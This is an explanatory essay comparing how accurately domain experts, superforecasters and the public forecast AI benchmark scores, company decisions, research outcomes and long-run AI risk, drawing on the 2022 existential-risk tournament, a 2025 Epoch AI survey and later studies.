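Based on the ratings of the five kinds of AI question, experts should have their largest advantage on experiments and company decisions, and little advantage on published trends. Most of the AI forecasts that can now be checked are about published trends, so there is far more evidence about those than about experiments or company decisions.

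### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters made forecasts about threats such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Participants also tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

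The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public were far less accurate, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

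Individual participants did not beat the baseline forecasts of "no change" or a continued trend. Both baselines were hard to beat because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the median beat "no change", but not that it beat the continued trend.

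The groups tied overall but differed on AI. Three of the questions asked about scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). A fourth asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Probability given to what happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
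|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters, but progress surprised them too. Their lead on all four outcomes is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the same improvements in language models probably raised all four results. The experts gave each outcome between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying those ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If the four count as a single outcome, the evidence favours the experts by only about 3 to 1.

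### Knowledge or optimism?

The AI experts may have done better because they knew more about AI, or because they expected fast progress in their own field, as enthusiasts for a technology often do, and AI happened to progress fast.

The tournament's questions about climate technology help separate these explanations. The domain experts were again more optimistic than the superforecasters about both green hydrogen (hydrogen made with renewable electricity) and direct air capture (removing carbon dioxide from the atmosphere), but this time they were less accurate.

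| Result in 2024 | Domain experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen, per kilogram | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

Optimism alone would produce this pattern. If experts in every field tend to predict fast progress, their forecasts will look accurate where progress is faster than expected and inaccurate where it is slower. The AI results therefore can't show that the experts had better information.

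The climate results don't show that the AI experts lacked useful knowledge. The price of hydrogen depends on electricity prices, subsidies and how many plants companies build, and an engineer may understand only some of these. Benchmark scores depend more directly on methods that AI researchers use every day. Knowledge could therefore have helped with AI but not with climate, as the conditions for skilled judgment would suggest. The tournament has in effect only two cases, a pleasant surprise and an unpleasant one, and both explanations fit them.

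Both groups found the QuALITY result the least surprising and the Olympiad result the most surprising. The experts gave higher probabilities throughout but showed little sign of knowing better than the other group which abilities would arrive first. Their higher probabilities seem to reflect a general expectation of fast progress more than detailed foresight, although that expectation may have rested on good evidence.

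Some of the experts' knowledge was recent news. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, examined the tournament's forecasts for MATH. In the first stage, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best score in 2024 would exceed 55%. But a model called Minerva had raised the record from 7% to 50% in July 2022, around the time they were forecasting. Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have done better just because they heard about Minerva in time. A generalist could learn the same thing quickly, and the superforecasters later raised their forecasts.

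Both groups still seemed to have set their upper limits too low after that, the superforecasters more so than the experts. In August 2023, Metaculus users gave the MATH score a 25% chance of exceeding the level that the superforecasters had given it a 5% chance of exceeding, and a 15% chance of exceeding the experts' equivalent level.

The tournament may also have missed some of what insiders knew. In a comment on Steinhardt's article, one participant says they skipped the MMLU question because they had learned GPT-4's result many months before the public. They could have forecast the score almost perfectly. When insiders abstain to protect confidential results, the comparison excludes the information that should give experts their largest advantage.

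### Forecasts for a single year

In July 2022, Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, also published his own probability distributions for the best MATH and MMLU scores a year later. The results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles, so neither surprised him much. He judged that Metaculus users, who made similar forecasts, did slightly better. An expert who practised calibration could evidently forecast a benchmark a year ahead, but so could a crowd of generalists.

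A larger test, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, analyses a survey of 421 people. Of these, 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. The first five rows of the table are benchmarks.

| Quantity | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
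| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

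Some respondents also gave ranges meant to have an 80% chance of containing the result. On the five benchmarks, an average of about 81% of the ranges contained it, which is excellent calibration by the standards of most professions. On revenue, only 58% did. This fits the ratings, in which people did well on closely tracked scores a year ahead and worse on adoption and public opinion.

The revenue forecasts were less accurate partly because the survey's starting figure for OpenAI dated from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the companies' combined annualised revenue at about $6.4 billion at the end of that year. Many respondents expected it to double or triple, to $19.2 billion at most, but it grew 4.8-fold.

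Respondents were also poor at predicting what companies would do. Many expected AI developers to avoid publishing high Cybench scores because these might suggest that their models were dangerous, and the median forecast was 20 points too low. The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks from its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The Brier score for those forecasts is about 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. Three questions are too few to prove much, but outsiders should find it hard to predict decisions that depend on a company's private tests and its own definitions.

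In the same survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected this later. Their forecasts were slightly less accurate, though the difference could be chance. Optimism helped in the 2022 tournament because nearly everyone had underestimated progress, and it stopped helping once the typical forecast was about right.

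### What has happened to LEAP's forecasts

LEAP's experts have again been too cautious. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a new model soon scored 33% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, which beat the median expert's forecast for 2026 and matched the median forecast for the end of 2030.

In April and May 2026, panellists forecast the longest time horizon, at 80% success instead of 50%, that an AI model would reach on METR's tasks by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 hours from superforecasters and 3 hours from the public. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

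All three groups seem to have relied on the older, slower trend. At that rate, doubling every seven months, the record would grow from 1.5 hours to about 3.4 hours by the end of December. At the more recent rate, doubling every three and a half months, it would reach nearly eight hours. The choice of trend mattered far more than specialised knowledge did, and the experts chose no better than the superforecasters.

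Experts are also not always the more optimistic group. In late 2025, they tended to expect more progress than superforecasters when the two groups disagreed. But by spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. If the difference in the 2022 tournament arose because experts were consistently more optimistic, that pattern has not lasted on this question.

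### Predicting experiments

The best-known test found no sign that experience helped AI researchers predict the results of experiments, which is where it should help most. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues recruited 25 language-model researchers, five for each of five topics. Two-thirds had published on their assigned topic. The researchers read descriptions of two methods and predicted which would do better on a set of benchmarks, spending about nine minutes on each pair.

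| Who predicted | Correct, out of 45 pairs |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of five researchers | 22 (48.9%) |
| Best researcher on each topic, chosen afterwards | 27 (60.0%) |
| Language model trained on 6,000 earlier pairs | 29 (64.4%) |

Even the 60% is not evidence of skill, because if five people each guessed at random on nine pairs, the best score would average about 69%. The researchers also agreed with one another little more than they would by chance. Each matched the majority 75% of the time, while five people guessing at random would each match their group's majority 69% of the time.

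The test had only 45 pairs, so it could have missed some skill among the researchers, and the model's lead over them could be luck. But the comparison was, if anything, harder on the model, which had to choose the same method whichever order the two were shown in. Wen and colleagues say that mathematically complex methods that didn't work often misled the researchers but not the model.

The results were partly predictable from the descriptions, since the trained model was right on 77% of the full set of 1,585 pairs. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar result for a far smaller model. After training on about 10,600 pairs, that model chose the better idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, which had no such training. However, most of the ideas in that test came from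 the same years as the training examples, so the model was not strictly forecasting.

A trained model gets thousands of examples labeled with the correct answer, while researchers mostly read papers in which the new method does better, and they rarely write down a prediction first. Their poor results therefore fit the conditions better than they first seem to. The researchers were also tested on other people's methods, described in a summary. Sehwag and colleagues found that natural scientists in a similar position were right only about 20% of the time. Someone predicting the next run in their own project would know much more.

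*TasteVal* comes closer to that situation. Its 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. Each worked on a problem related to their own research and decided which experiments a coding agent should run, seeing each result before choosing the next. They had up to 40 hours of computing time on one chip. AI models then attempted the same problems under the same limits.

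Averaged across the problems, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. But the scores measure how well people and models chose experiments, not whether they predicted the results. The study also had no human novices to compare with the experts, so it can't show how much the experts gained from experience.

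### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk

Participants in the 2022 tournament also estimated the risk of various catastrophes by 2100. The most accurate short-range forecasters did not share a view of those risks that others might have had reason to adopt. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and beliefs about each long-run risk, and none was statistically significant.

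This could partly be because the test was weak. Only a few of the 38 questions concerned AI, and luck affects scores on so few questions, which hides real relationships. Even with all 169 participants, a correlation would have to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. But a strong correlation would only have shown what accurate short-range forecasters believe about 2100, not whether they are right.

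AI experts' greater accuracy on the benchmarks doesn't mean that their greater worry about AI deserves more trust, because the disagreement about the risk is so large. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views. The worried group, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

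Benchmark results are mostly evidence about how soon powerful AI will arrive. If the sceptics had put the chance of it arriving this century at 50% and then became certain it would, with nothing else in their reasoning changed, their estimate would double to 0.24%. That is still less than an eightieth of the other group's estimate. Nearly all of the disagreement must then be about what powerful AI would do and whether people could control it, and mathematics scores are weak evidence about both.

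Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* of slow feedback and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". The 22 participants tried to find better proxies by looking for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the risk as much as possible.
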